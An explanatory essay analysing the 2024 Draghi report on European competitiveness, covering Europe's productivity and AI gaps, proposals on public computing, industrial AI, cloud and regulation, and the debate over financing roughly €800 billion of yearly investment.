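# The Draghi report of 2024 on European competitiveness and Europe's gap in AI

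## Europe's lag in technology and AI, as the report described it in September 2024

Mario Draghi is an Italian economist who ran the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019 and led Italy's government from 2021 to 2022. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive, which drafts its laws), asked him how the EU could stay prosperous with slower productivity growth, an ageing population, higher energy prices and stronger foreign competition. He delivered his report, *The future of European competitiveness*, in September 2024. The Commission's official page presents it as Draghi's "personal vision". Its recommendations are not binding. The Commission may turn them into draft laws, which the member states and the European Parliament can still reject.

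Part A of Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) sets out the strategy in six chapters, which cover the diagnosis, innovation, energy, security, financing and governance. Part B contains the detailed analysis and most of the recommendations, with ten chapters on single sectors, such as cars or pharmaceuticals, and five on matters common to all sectors, such as skills and competition policy. The argument about AI is mainly in Part A's chapter on innovation and Part B's chapter on digital technology. Draghi warned that Europe's present course led to "slow agony". Many have ignored this warning, according to Cassidy (2026) in *America and Europe have taken different routes on trying to 'control AI'*.

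### Output per hour

The report's argument starts from labour productivity, or output per hour worked. For decades, a growing workforce helped raise Europe's GDP. The workforce is no longer growing, and on the projections Draghi uses, the EU will be losing close to 2 million workers a year by 2040. If output per hour kept rising at 0.7% a year, its average since 2015, this would only offset the loss of workers, and GDP in 2050 would be about the same as it is now.

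In 1945 an hour of work in Europe produced 22% of what an hour produced in the United States, in large part because of the war. By 1995 the figure was 95%, and it has since fallen below 80%. The series comes from the economists Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, and uses eleven countries, most of them in western Europe, to represent the EU. For the figure to fall from 95% to 80% in 27 years, American productivity has to grow only about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than Europe's.

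The size of the gap in total GDP between the EU and the US depends on the prices used. At 2015 prices, it grew from a little over 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in the cost of living, the 2023 gap was 12%. Part of the gap reflects faster population growth in the US. GDP per head, also at purchasing power parity, was 31% lower in the EU in 2002 and 34% lower in 2023. Draghi notes in a footnote that the figure for any one year is only indicative. He attributes around 70% of the gap per head to lower productivity in the EU. The rest must come from fewer hours worked per inhabitant, which is presumably a choice for some Europeans.

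The gap in levels has widened, though by less on some measures than on the most striking one. Draghi then asked which industries account for the gap.

### The calculation without information technology

Draghi compared productivity growth from 2000 to 2019, excluding computer and electronics manufacturing and information and communication activities. In the remaining industries, output per hour grew 0.8% a year in the US and 0.6% in the ten European countries that the industry database EU KLEMS covers (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). Productivity in the EU's 27 member states as a whole grew 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year faster than in those ten, so Draghi considers the true gap between the EU and the US close to zero. With the technology industries excluded, he finds that productivity grew faster in the EU than in the US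 from 2013 to 2019.

The correction from ten countries to 27 matters a lot. A difference of 0.2 percentage points a year compounds to about 4% of output per hour over 19 years, which is small compared with the whole gap but not negligible. Many of the added countries are poorer members in Central and Eastern Europe, which had more room to grow by adopting methods already common further west. Western Europe could therefore have slipped a little in ordinary industries too, even with parity for the 27 as a whole.

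At the launch, Draghi described the result more loosely than the written report did. He spoke of an experiment in which "we removed the US high tech sector" and European productivity came out slightly better (ANSA, 2024). That matches the written result for 2013 to 2019, but the result for the full two decades is rough equality, and only after the correction.

The exercise is a piece of accounting that locates the gap in one part of the economy but does not show why that part did so much better in America. Differences in market size, finance, regulation, skills or management could all produce the same table. Draghi cites research by Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, and by Schivardi and Schmitz, to support the view that uneven management practices probably slowed the adoption of information technology in Europe in the late 1990s and 2000s, especially in small firms. If management explains a large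 part of the gap, a bigger home market would help less than he hopes.

The boundary of the "technology sector" is also a problem, and Draghi thinks it may make his own figure too low. American finance and professional services also had high productivity growth, which he attributes to their heavy use of information technology. The calculation doesn't count those industries as technology, so it misses much of the benefit to technology's users. Europe did better than the US in transport equipment, agriculture, and wholesale and retail trade, but he explains the retail result partly as catching up with American innovations of the previous decade, such as online shopping and modern stock control. Europe can catch up on those only once, so its parity with the US outside technology is less reassuring than it first appears.

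Most commentary accepted the diagnosis. The Martens Centre, the think tank of the European People's Party, to which von der Leyen belongs, identifies the lost digital race as the key reason for the difference in growth per head in *Is Draghi Right* (2025). ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank on technology policy, objected to some of Draghi's remedies but found his emphasis on innovation consistent with many earlier studies of growth. This agreement gives the diagnosis some support, since the general link between technology and growth is well established, but it does not independently verify the calculation.

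The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* links today's alarm to European worries about Japan and the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 1993, when Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, blamed the continent's troubles on too little investment in high technology. The economist Paul Krugman answered Delors in a 1994 essay that called competitiveness a dangerous obsession. He argued that countries do not compete as companies do, and that living standards depend mostly on productivity at home. Draghi largely avoids the mistake Krugman described, since he rejects a zero-sum contest for market share and defines the aim as faster productivity growth. Krugman's point still applies to country rankings in AI. Europe does not lose simply because America trains more AI models, but it does if European firms end up less productive or pay heavily for something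 they could have made.

### The AI figures of 2024

Draghi worried that Europe would fall behind in AI as it had with the internet. Much of his evidence concerns foundation models, large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The table gives his main comparisons, most of which describe 2023 or earlier.

| Measure | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models developed since 2017 | 73% | 15% | not given |
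| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $68 billion | $15 billion | $8 billion |
| Share of funding for leading AI start-ups | 61% | 17% | 6% |
| Investment in cutting-edge generative AI (OECD estimate) | $21.5 billion | not given | €0.2 billion |

The 73% became the best-known number. Draghi took it from a 2023 feasibility study on building large AI models in Germany, so the count ends in 2023 at the latest, and it gives a minor model from 2019 the same weight as a leading one. Part A rounds it to "around 70%". The other 12% covers every country outside the US and China, so Europe's own share was lower still. The funding shares come from a 2023 paper by Renda and Balland of the Brussels think tank CEPS and cover only the top start-ups. None of these sources is very strong alone, but they all show Europe behind, and the gaps are large enough that errors of definition are unlikely to reverse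 them.

AI also depends on cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, held about 65% of the European cloud market, while Deutsche Telekom, the largest European operator, held 2%. Draghi thought Europe had already lost the general cloud market. He was more hopeful about AI for particular industries, and pointed to some European strengths, including around 22% of worldwide activity in autonomous robotics.

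Draghi reported that only 11% of EU companies had adopted AI, against a target of 75% for 2030. He also warned that Europe could come to depend completely on models designed abroad. heise online's *Draghi competition report* highlighted both points.

How much Europe's lag matters depends on how much AI helps the economy, and Draghi called the estimates uncertain. He cited an April 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expected AI to raise total factor productivity (the part of output that more labour and capital do not explain) by less than 1% over ten years. If he is right, Europe's lag in AI would do its economy little harm. But Acemoglu was writing about the models of 2023 and early 2024, and later models can do far more.

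### From a divided market to few AI firms

Draghi first blames divisions within the Single Market, the EU's common market for goods, services, capital and workers. A company that sells software in all 27 countries still faces different national rules, tax procedures and regulators. Each new country adds fixed costs that an American firm mostly avoids when it expands from one state to the next. Draghi also blames the EU's own technology laws.

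Expansion within the EU therefore promises less growth, and a company with modest prospects needs less money. The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital funds, against 52% for the US and 40% for China. Draghi thinks the supply is small in large part because demand for capital is weak, whereas the common view is that European start-ups struggle to raise money because investors are scarce. Ambitious founders then go to American investors and grow in the American market. Between 2008 and 2021 Europeans founded 147 "unicorns", start-ups that later reached a value of more than $1 billion, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, the great majority to the US.

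The evidence does not establish whether European companies raise less capital because investors are scarce or because the companies have little demand for it. The EIB, the EU's public investment bank, found that European scale-ups raise on average 50% less capital than American ones in their first ten years, but either explanation would produce that result. The 40 departures are also ambiguous, since a founder may leave for customers or for money. Part B emphasizes the supply of capital more than Part A does, and cites the lack of large pension funds. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, because merging capital markets does little for companies that have no use for the money.

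No EU company worth more than €100 billion has been started from scratch in the past fifty years, while all six US companies worth more than €1 trillion were. With few new large companies, Europe's research spending stays in the same industries. In the 2000s the top three corporate spenders on research and innovation in the US were car and drug companies, but by the 2020s they were digital companies. In Europe car makers have dominated the top three throughout. Clemens Fuest, Jean Tirole and their co-authors named this pattern the "middle technology trap". Companies invest in mature products with declining returns, and nobody builds the industries that would justify larger investments. Relative to GDP, EU companies spent about half as much on research and innovation as US companies in 2021, a shortfall of around €270 billion.

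The cost of training a leading AI model had grown two- to threefold each year for eight years, and Draghi expected it to reach $1 billion soon and perhaps $10 billion by 2030. Companies that cannot raise late-stage capital drop out of this competition early.

The divided market also slows the use of AI because firms that operate in only one country stay small, and small firms adopt AI less. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses used AI, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones. A large company can spread the fixed cost of adopting AI over more revenue, and it usually has more data and more specialised managers.

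Two facts fit poorly with this causal chain. The first is that the rest of Europe's economy kept pace with America's despite fragmentation. The best explanation is probably that the Single Market works better for goods than for services, and that software, which costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to supply to each extra customer, gains more from scale than most products do. The second is South Korea's record in AI, given that its home market is far smaller than the EU's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts five notable AI models from South Korea in 2025, more than from all of Europe. Four came from LG AI Research, part of an old industrial conglomerate of the sort that, on Draghi's account, should stick to mature products. A large unified market may help a great deal without being necessary.

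### The same measures in 2025 and 2026

Draghi updated the count of models in a speech in Brussels in September 2025, saying that the US had produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three, according to a news story on the website of the radio station 97.9 WEVE. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the US, 30 from China and two from Europe, only one of which is from the EU (one is French, the other British). The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose the entries by hand and keep adding older models. The EU's drop from three to one is therefore too small to call a trend, but its gap with China is too large to dismiss in the same way.

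Mistral, the Paris company that Draghi named as one of the few in Europe building generative models, is Europe's best case on quality, which counts do not measure. In early December 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page gave the company's strongest model, Mistral Large 4, a score of 26 on an index of nine tests. Medium 3.5, from Mistral's previous flagship line, scored 5. Two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, top Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka breaks the 26 down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Mistral is therefore weakest in coding and science, where a lead could speed up further research.

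On a second test, Mistral Large 4 came closer to some competitors but was still far behind the leader. It scored 13.9% on *DAYJOB*, a set of 60 software-engineering tasks from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 50.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1% and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, leads over Mistral equivalent to one or two tasks.

Mistral publishes the weights of Large 4, so anyone can download and run the model. Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight models, though Europe might have hoped to, since developing them takes less capital than competing at the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that Chinese laboratories had made all ten of the best open-weight models, and that the two best from elsewhere were Google's and Nvidia's.

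AI investment elsewhere has become even harder for Europe to match. Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the US in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web (2026). These sums cover more than venture capital, so they are not directly comparable with the figures in Draghi's table. They complicate his argument, because China built 30 notable models with less than a twentieth of America's private investment. State money and cheaper methods may explain part of that, but private capital alone clearly does not determine who builds models. Its effect on start-ups is clearer. *Funding the AI Economy* (European Commission, 2025) puts AI at nearly half of all venture capital worldwide, which means that Europe's long-standing weakness in venture capital now mainly affects AI.

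AI adoption in Europe has clearly risen. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports the EU statistics agency's figures for firms with ten or more employees: 7.7% used AI in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The share more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Draghi's 11% matches none of these years, so the series is a better guide to the change than a comparison with his figure. If the share kept rising by 6.5 points a year, as it did in 2025, a little over half of firms would use AI in 2030, well short of 75%. Adoption varies widely between countries, and in Bulgaria it was still below 9%.

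Use among individuals is similar, with about a fifth of Europeans aged 25 to 64 using generative AI for work, according to the European Data Portal. Neither figure distinguishes companies that have rebuilt their production around AI from those whose staff draft letters with a chatbot, or firms that rent an American model from those that run Mistral's.

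## What the report proposed for computing, industrial AI and regulation

Draghi wanted the EU to bring most of its AI policy into one new law, the "EU Cloud and AI Development Act". Part B of *The future of European competitiveness* lists seven proposals for it, on public computers, AI for particular industries, supervised experiments and the cloud. Over the next five years, Europe was to gain a strong position in AI built into products it already makes well, such as industrial robots and chemicals. Draghi did not call for a European equivalent of the best American general models, and economists have disagreed since about whether Europe needs one.

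### Free computing in exchange for a stake

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which European start-ups often get through agreements with American technology companies. Draghi saw an alternative in EuroHPC, the EU's joint programme of public supercomputers, launched in 2018. Six member states host the network, and in 2024 three of its machines, in Finland, Italy and Spain, ranked among the world's ten most powerful. Scientists were still the main users, but the Commission was starting to admit AI start-ups. Draghi proposed adding capacity for AI training, along with cloud and storage services so that companies could adapt finished models and run them for customers on the same network.

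Draghi's "federated AI model" is an arrangement for sharing hardware, not an AI model in the usual sense. Public centres and private companies would link their machines, and developers could use both. Draghi hoped this would give Europe more scale. It probably would for many medium-sized jobs, but it would help less with a single very large one, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and links between distant sites are slower than those inside one building.

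The report proposed that public computing centres hold competitions for free computing time. Winners would give the centre equity options, royalties or dividends in return, and the centres would spend this income on maintenance and new machines.

In a hypothetical example, a company of fifteen people in Lyon wins €1 million worth of computing time to train a model that spots faulty welds in camera images. In return, the computing centre gets a ten-year option to buy 5% of the company's shares for €1 million, their value when the option is granted. If the company fails, the option is worthless and the public has lost €1 million. If a larger company later buys the business for €200 million, the centre's 5% is worth €10 million, which is €9 million more than it pays for the shares. That gain would cover nine such grants, provided that later investors had not diluted the centre's stake. A royalty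 of 1% of sales would bring in money sooner, but it would take cash from the company when it had least to spare.

A public share in the profits can help justify the spending, as the digital-policy think tank Open Future argues in *Draghi's Plan*. But the income would come slowly. A start-up may take a decade to be sold or list its shares, while AI chips lose their value within nine months, according to an estimate cited in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), a brief from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel. Even if the chips last several times longer, the scheme could supplement public money but not replace it. Founders who expect great success also have a reason to pay cash for computing and keep their shares, which would leave the public with stakes in the less promising start-ups.

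Bruegel also asked what would happen after training ended. The Lyon company would need computing power every day to process its customers' images, and more of it as the company grew. Draghi's plan to run finished models on EuroHPC partly addresses this, but he did not explain how the centres would divide scarce time between companies and scientists. Free computing for chosen companies is also a subsidy, so his plan would have required changes to the EU's state aid rules, as he acknowledged.

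Draghi's proposals would not have paid for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of the day. EuroHPC's whole budget for 2021 to 2027 was €7 billion. Bruegel cites an estimate that the hardware costs ten times as much as a training run. Draghi forecast runs costing $1 billion and later $10 billion, which would require about $10 billion of hardware soon and perhaps $100 billion by 2030. On Bruegel's figures, matching Meta's reported 600,000 chips at one EuroHPC supercomputer would cost $18 billion, more than twice the EuroHPC budget. Bruegel's total of $162 billion a year assumes doing this at all nine and replacing every chip annually, which nobody had proposed. The proposals could still help companies like the one in Lyon, which needs a tiny fraction of that computing power.

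### Pooled data for ten industries

The "Vertical AI Priorities Plan" concerns vertical AI, which is built for one industry, often on that industry's own data. It covers car making, advanced manufacturing and robotics, energy, telecoms, agriculture, aerospace, defence, environmental forecasting, pharmaceuticals and healthcare. In each, companies would voluntarily pool data, which developers would use to train shared models in open-source frameworks. Participants would get EU money for development and an exemption from parts of competition law. Draghi thought the pools were necessary because Europe lacks large data sets, whereas American companies build their own and China's central institutions can combine data from many sources.

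The exemption matters because competitors that exchange information can also use it to fix prices or divide up customers. There is little risk of this when five car makers share pictures of faulty welds, but a lot when they share order books. Draghi did not distinguish between technical and commercial data, though he wanted the plan's governance to be independent of individual businesses. Exempting only technical data would probably keep much of the benefit at a lower risk.

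Draghi proposed a "CERN-like AI incubator" to coordinate the work, modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. His example is a factory owner who wants to know whether the factory can make a new product. The owner could find out with a digital twin, a software copy of the factory, its robots and its processes, with AI on top. But the owner, the robot maker and the AI developer each have only part of what the copy requires, and if each waits for the others, nobody builds it. The incubator would bring them together in a laboratory for their industry. Public competitions, or "grand challenges", would then tackle the problems the laboratories had defined, with fewer teams at each stage and more money for each team.

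Fraunhofer ISST, a German software research institute, objected that Draghi did not treat data sharing as essential to his plan. The incentives to share are weak. The car maker with the best data on faults gains least from a common pool, and legal protection makes sharing safe but not profitable. Bruegel doubted that specialised AI needed subsidies, because developers were already releasing more than a dozen adapted models an hour. But its examples are shopping assistants and models that a company adapts with its own data, which do not require several companies to cooperate. The case for public money is better for the factory twin, which does require such cooperation.

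In a 2024 piece for Project Syndicate, the investors Bertrand Badré and Charles Ferguson opposed large government-run research programmes, citing CERN itself as a counterexample. The World Wide Web began there, but American start-ups did almost all the work of commercialising it. The grand challenges partly meet this objection, since start-ups could win them. The list of industries has remained open to revision. According to *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (Gaveas, 2026), the EU's envoy for industrial AI chose six priority sectors in November 2026.

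### American cloud technology under European control

In Part A of *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi called it "too late" to develop full challengers to the hyperscalers, the very large American cloud companies, because the investment would be too large and would take money from industries where Europe had better prospects. A cloud company's costs per customer fall as it grows, and it can sell storage, computing and software together, which makes customers reluctant to leave. European providers' share of their home market had fallen below 16% by 2021. Draghi judged the results of several joint European projects, including Gaia-X, "minimal so far".

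Draghi settled for "sovereign cloud" services, in which a European company controls encryption and security while its customers use American cloud technology. A hospital, for example, could store patient records with a European operator that alone holds the keys. The American supplier could not read the records, but it could still stop updating the software the service depends on. Draghi conceded that such services are not fully sovereign in technology.

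To enlarge the market for European providers, Draghi wanted one set of requirements for cloud purchases by public bodies, with exceptions for areas such as defence. A "passport" would let a provider from one member state sell in all of them, and governments could no longer add their own data rules to EU law. Approved data brokers would check in advance that data met legal requirements, so that the Lyon company, for instance, could use other firms' images without working out the law itself. For less sensitive services, he favoured open trade with the United States. Bruegel accepted there might be too little competition in the cloud, but replied that mergers among small European providers would not supply the software and platform services they lack.

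### Fewer barriers for young companies

Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. That is about ten per member state, so only a company operating in every member state could have to deal with them all. He argued that compliance costs burden small companies most, while large ones, which are often American, can afford them.

Draghi singled out two laws. One was the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He complained that some of the best models already exceeded this threshold. That is a weak objection if lawmakers meant to cover the most capable models. A stronger objection is that a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. His proposal to review AI laws about every three years would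 help with that.

Draghi complained that national authorities apply the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data, differently and that it overlaps with the AI Act. For example, the GDPR allows researchers to use patient data under certain conditions, but some member states have made much less use of this than others, so drug developers cannot access many electronic records. He wanted simpler rules for small companies and the same enforcement in every member state. He also wanted to harmonise national "sandboxes", supervised trials under relaxed rules. The Lyon company could then test its model on a working production line under the same conditions in Germany as in France, and regulators would learn which rules got in the way.

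Under the report's proposal, a company that wanted to open an office in Germany could become an "Innovative European Company". This new legal status is a form of 28th regime, an optional set of EU-wide company rules alongside the 27 national ones. The company would have one digital identity, valid in every member state, and could open subsidiaries without incorporating separately in each. Common rules would cover company law, insolvency and a few parts of labour law and tax, and the EU would extend them over time. Most employment and tax rules would stay national at first, so the company would still need local advice to hire staff in Germany.

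Badré and Ferguson think fragmentation matters less than what the rules require and how officials apply them. They point out that Israel and Taiwan have strong start-ups despite small home markets. They describe a founder in Germany who had to pay a lawyer to read her an entire document in German and an interpreter to repeat it in English. A common statute would help her only if it replaced such procedures. Some national rules, however, are both burdensome in themselves and a cause of fragmentation. Spain's simplified procedure for start-ups requires 60% of employees to have Spanish contracts, which penalises companies that expand abroad.

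### Building frontier models or using them

Bruegel thought it a mistake for the EU to "play the US at its own game". Frontier AI is expensive to develop, and a developer also needs a way to earn back what it spends. Microsoft can put AI into its office software, Meta into advertising and Google into search. Even with free public computers, a European developer would have no such outlet and might have to sell through American companies anyway. Bruegel also argued that most of the productivity gain comes from using AI, and that smaller models or applications built on existing ones can deliver it far more cheaply. It therefore wanted regulators to allow partnerships and even mergers between European start-ups and American technology companies, unless the contracts shut out competitors. Bruegel's *Europe's artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) makes a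 similar argument.

Badré and Ferguson argued that Draghi had understated the stakes. They compared AI with the first Industrial Revolution and expected the race to determine the distribution of wealth and power for generations. But they did not want a public frontier laboratory either. They proposed easier conditions for start-ups, including simpler incorporation, fewer immigration barriers and a single capital market.

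The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, argues against specialising. It says general models already beat specialised ones at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness, so Europe must develop its own general models. The claim about performance is a serious problem for Draghi's ten-industry plan. It is less of a problem for Bruegel's position, because a manufacturer can use the best general model whoever makes it. Europe needs to build one only if it cannot count on access to foreign models.

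Europe could lose that access. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes a scenario from June 2026, called Europe 2031, in which the American government rations Europe's access to computing. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it illustrates the risk in Bruegel's advice, which is that European companies could adopt AI very well and still lose access to it through a decision in Washington.

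*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera, Aghion and colleagues, September 2026) centres on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models. It also discusses a European model, but puts access to foreign ones first because of the "extremely high costs" of building one. The group behind the paper includes Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Margrethe Vestager, who ran EU competition policy for a decade. The paper also lists as contributors Bertin Martens of Bruegel and Daron Acemoglu, whose low estimate of AI's effect on productivity Draghi had cited, though being listed does not imply agreement with the whole text.

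Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that the group wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, up from about 5%. Europe would have to much more than triple its own capacity, because the world total is growing too. If the world total quadrupled by 2030, Europe would need twelve times its present capacity. The group also wants willing member states to use Europe's hold on parts of the supply chain as leverage, above all ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips.

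More computing capacity in Europe would make it easier to run foreign models there, and to fall back on downloadable ones if the best became unavailable. Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers, since the chips come largely from the American company Nvidia. The new capacity could also go unused. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe’s AI Future?* criticises the EU for investing in large AI infrastructure with little coordination with its programmes for adoption. Bruegel's argument about the cost of building a frontier model has held up well, and the 2026 strategy largely accepts it. The harder disagreement now is over how much to spend on protecting Europe against losing access to foreign models.

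### Whether regulation causes the gap

Draghi wrote that Europe faced "an unavoidable trade-off" between strong safeguards set in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument in 2025, telling the EU that its digital rules had made it "late to the race" in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* In October 2026 a coalition of European entrepreneurs and scientists put "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five demands in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*. The entrepreneurs know the burden of regulation firsthand, but they would also gain from lighter rules.

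The law professor Anu Bradford disputes the link between digital regulation and Europe's lag in technology. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) attributes America's lead to deeper features of its legal and technological system, including a unified market, deep capital markets, forgiving bankruptcy law and an ability to attract foreign talent. Draghi agrees with much of this and also puts the divided market first, but they differ over whether looser digital rules would add much.

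The timing supports Bradford's argument. Europe began to fall behind in productivity after 1995, but the GDPR has applied only since 2018, and the AI Act became law in 2024, after the period that most of Draghi's AI figures describe. The timing is not conclusive, because the EU had an earlier data protection law from 1995 and companies may hold back before a new law takes effect. Still, Draghi's complaint about the AI Act is better read as a forecast of the law's effects than as an explanation of the gap he measured.

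Draghi's claims about the GDPR have stronger support. Bruegel cites four studies as evidence that it reduced investment in online services for consumers. Meta also held back its most advanced models in the EU at the request of Ireland's data regulator. Neither fact explains why so few European companies build frontier models, and Meta's decision limited what Europeans could use more than what they could make. Regulation may therefore slow adoption more than development. If Bruegel is right that adoption brings most of the gains, Europe could lose a large share of them.

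Civil-society groups question the standard Draghi uses to judge the rules. *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy* (2024), from the American research group AI Now, treats his concern with hyperscalers and foundation models as part of a narrow focus on competitiveness. The group's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) calls for a "coherent public-interest vision". If a privacy law is meant to stop some services, less investment in them can mean that the law is working. Even Bruegel accepts that consumers may be better off without some of these services.

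Only some of Draghi's remedies involve the trade-off he described. Enforcing the GDPR the same way in all 27 EU countries could cut costs without weakening anyone's rights, and Bradford's argument is no reason to oppose it. Excusing small companies from rules that protect the public does involve the trade-off, because a small company's AI can also harm people. The antitrust exemption for pooled data does too, because it could raise prices for the participating companies' customers.

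## The €750–800 billion estimate and the dispute over how to pay for it

Draghi estimated that his whole strategy needs at least €750–800 billion of extra investment every year from 2025 to 2030, equal to 4.4–4.7% of the EU's GDP in 2023. Computing and industrial AI account for a small part of this. Total investment would rise from about 22% of GDP to about 27%, a rate Europe has not reached since the post-war decades.

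### What the estimate covers

The sum combines private and public investment, though ABC News' *Mario Draghi has solutions for Europe's sluggish economy. Will EU governments listen?* presented all of it as public. Companies and households have historically made about four fifths of Europe's productive investment (all investment except housing). At that ratio, the private sector would supply €600–640 billion a year and governments €150–160 billion. The public part is about 0.9% of GDP, almost as much as the EU's annual budget.

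Draghi compared the total with Marshall Plan investment, which he put at 1–2% of GDP a year. The comparison makes his figure look more extreme than it is, because Marshall aid was public money and only a fifth of his total would be. That fifth would be slightly smaller than the Marshall Plan relative to GDP.

About €450 billion of the annual total is for the green transition, as the Bocconi University economist Daniel Gros points out in *The EU's latest proposal to save its economy* (Cyprus Mail, 2024). The Commission estimated in June 2024 that the EU needed an extra €500 billion for defence over ten years, or €50 billion a year. That leaves €250–300 billion for digital technology and innovation, which covers telecom networks, chips and research in other fields as well as AI. Even a training run costing $10 billion, the price Draghi thought possible by 2030, would take little more than 1%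 of one year's total. The argument over the €800 billion is therefore mostly about energy and transport, and a government that wanted to spend less on the climate could halve the estimate without cutting anything for AI.

Draghi took the components from Commission estimates and converted the older ones to 2025 prices. ECB economists had published a similar estimate in June 2024 of about €770 billion a year, or €5.4 trillion for 2025 to 2031. They too relied on Commission estimates, along with figures from NATO, so their result doesn't independently confirm Draghi's. Gros complained that the 400-page report included only a few paragraphs and one short table on the estimate, and did not explain which projects the money would pay for. Draghi thought the total was probably too low, because it leaves out much of the cost of skills, climate adaptation and new factories for critical technologies.

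### What the economic models assume

The Commission and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) each simulated an investment programme of this size for Draghi. In the Commission's version, investment rises by about 5% of GDP for ten years, after which governments gradually withdraw their support. Output is 2% higher by 2030 and 6% higher after 15 years than without the programme. Because spending rises before the new factories and power lines are ready, inflation is about 1.2 percentage points higher for the first five years and takes roughly 15 years to return to its previous path. Draghi called the inflationary pressure "limited and temporary", which seems to understate this result.

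The IMF found a smaller effect on inflation, half a percentage point after five years, and output 5% higher after ten. But it assumed that total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by 2% and that capital would become slightly cheaper for companies.

In both simulations, companies invest more because governments subsidise them. Draghi also considered whether markets could supply the private share, about 4% of GDP, without subsidies. In the Commission's model, this would require the cost of capital to fall by about 2.5 percentage points. For example, a company that now rejects any project returning less than 8% would have to accept projects returning 5.5%. Draghi expected better capital markets to achieve a much smaller fall, and the IMF assumed only 0.2 points. If investment responded in proportion, that would bring in around €55 billion a year, less than a tenth of the private share.

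Governments would therefore have to pay for subsidies or tax breaks as well as their own investment. In some scenarios, their direct investment alone reaches half of the programme. Draghi argued that if total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 2% within ten years, the extra tax revenue from growth could cover up to a third of the public cost, provided governments did not spend it on something else. He considered 2% modest because *The future of European competitiveness* puts American TFP more than 20% above Europe's.

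The 2% is the modellers' assumption, though, and neither model shows that Draghi's reforms would produce it. Without it, government budgets in the Commission's simulation return to their previous path only in year 20. A finance minister would have to accept a worse budget through several elections in return for growth that depends on reforms in 26 other countries.

### From savings accounts to shares

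EU households saved €1,390 billion in 2022, against €840 billion in the US. Yet between 2009 and 2023 household wealth grew by 55% in the euro area and by 151% in the US. Draghi attributed this largely to the low returns Europeans earn on their savings. Part of the difference arises because statisticians count the money in American pension funds as wealth, but not the state pensions that most Europeans rely on.

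European companies depend heavily on bank loans, which suit a steelworks better than an AI start-up. The start-up may lose money for years, and because its main assets are software and skilled staff, it has little that a bank can easily value, or sell if the loan goes bad. Draghi wanted a Capital Markets Union to channel more of Europe's savings into equity in such companies.

Suppose a Portuguese pension fund is considering an investment in a Finnish software company. If the company fails, Finnish law determines which creditors are paid first. The fund must pay a lawyer to find out what it would recover, demand a higher return to cover the uncertainty, or keep its money in Portugal. Draghi wanted to align insolvency laws, which would remove that cost, and to end the complicated tax procedures that can leave cross-border investors taxed twice.

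National supervisors interpret EU rules differently, so Draghi proposed turning ESMA, the EU body that coordinates them, into a single supervisor like the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It would directly oversee the largest companies that issue securities, exchanges operating in several countries, and clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and complete the trade if either defaults. National supervisors would continue to oversee local companies. The US has one clearing house and one securities depository for all share trades, while Europe has more than 20 such institutions for shares alone. Draghi wanted to merge the largest first. He expected resistance from national authorities and from trading platforms that profit from the present divisions.

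Pension saving could help young companies more than any of these legal changes, because pension funds can invest large sums and wait decades for a return. Pension assets were 32% of GDP in the EU in 2022, compared with 142% in the US, and the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden held 62% of the EU's total. Sweden automatically puts 2.5% of pensionable income into funds that savers can choose. Over ten years, more than 500 companies listed their shares there, more than in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Spain combined. Draghi encouraged other countries to expand workplace pensions, with tax relief on contributions. But new funds take decades to build up, and in countries where workers pay for current pensions, they would have to save for their own at the same time.

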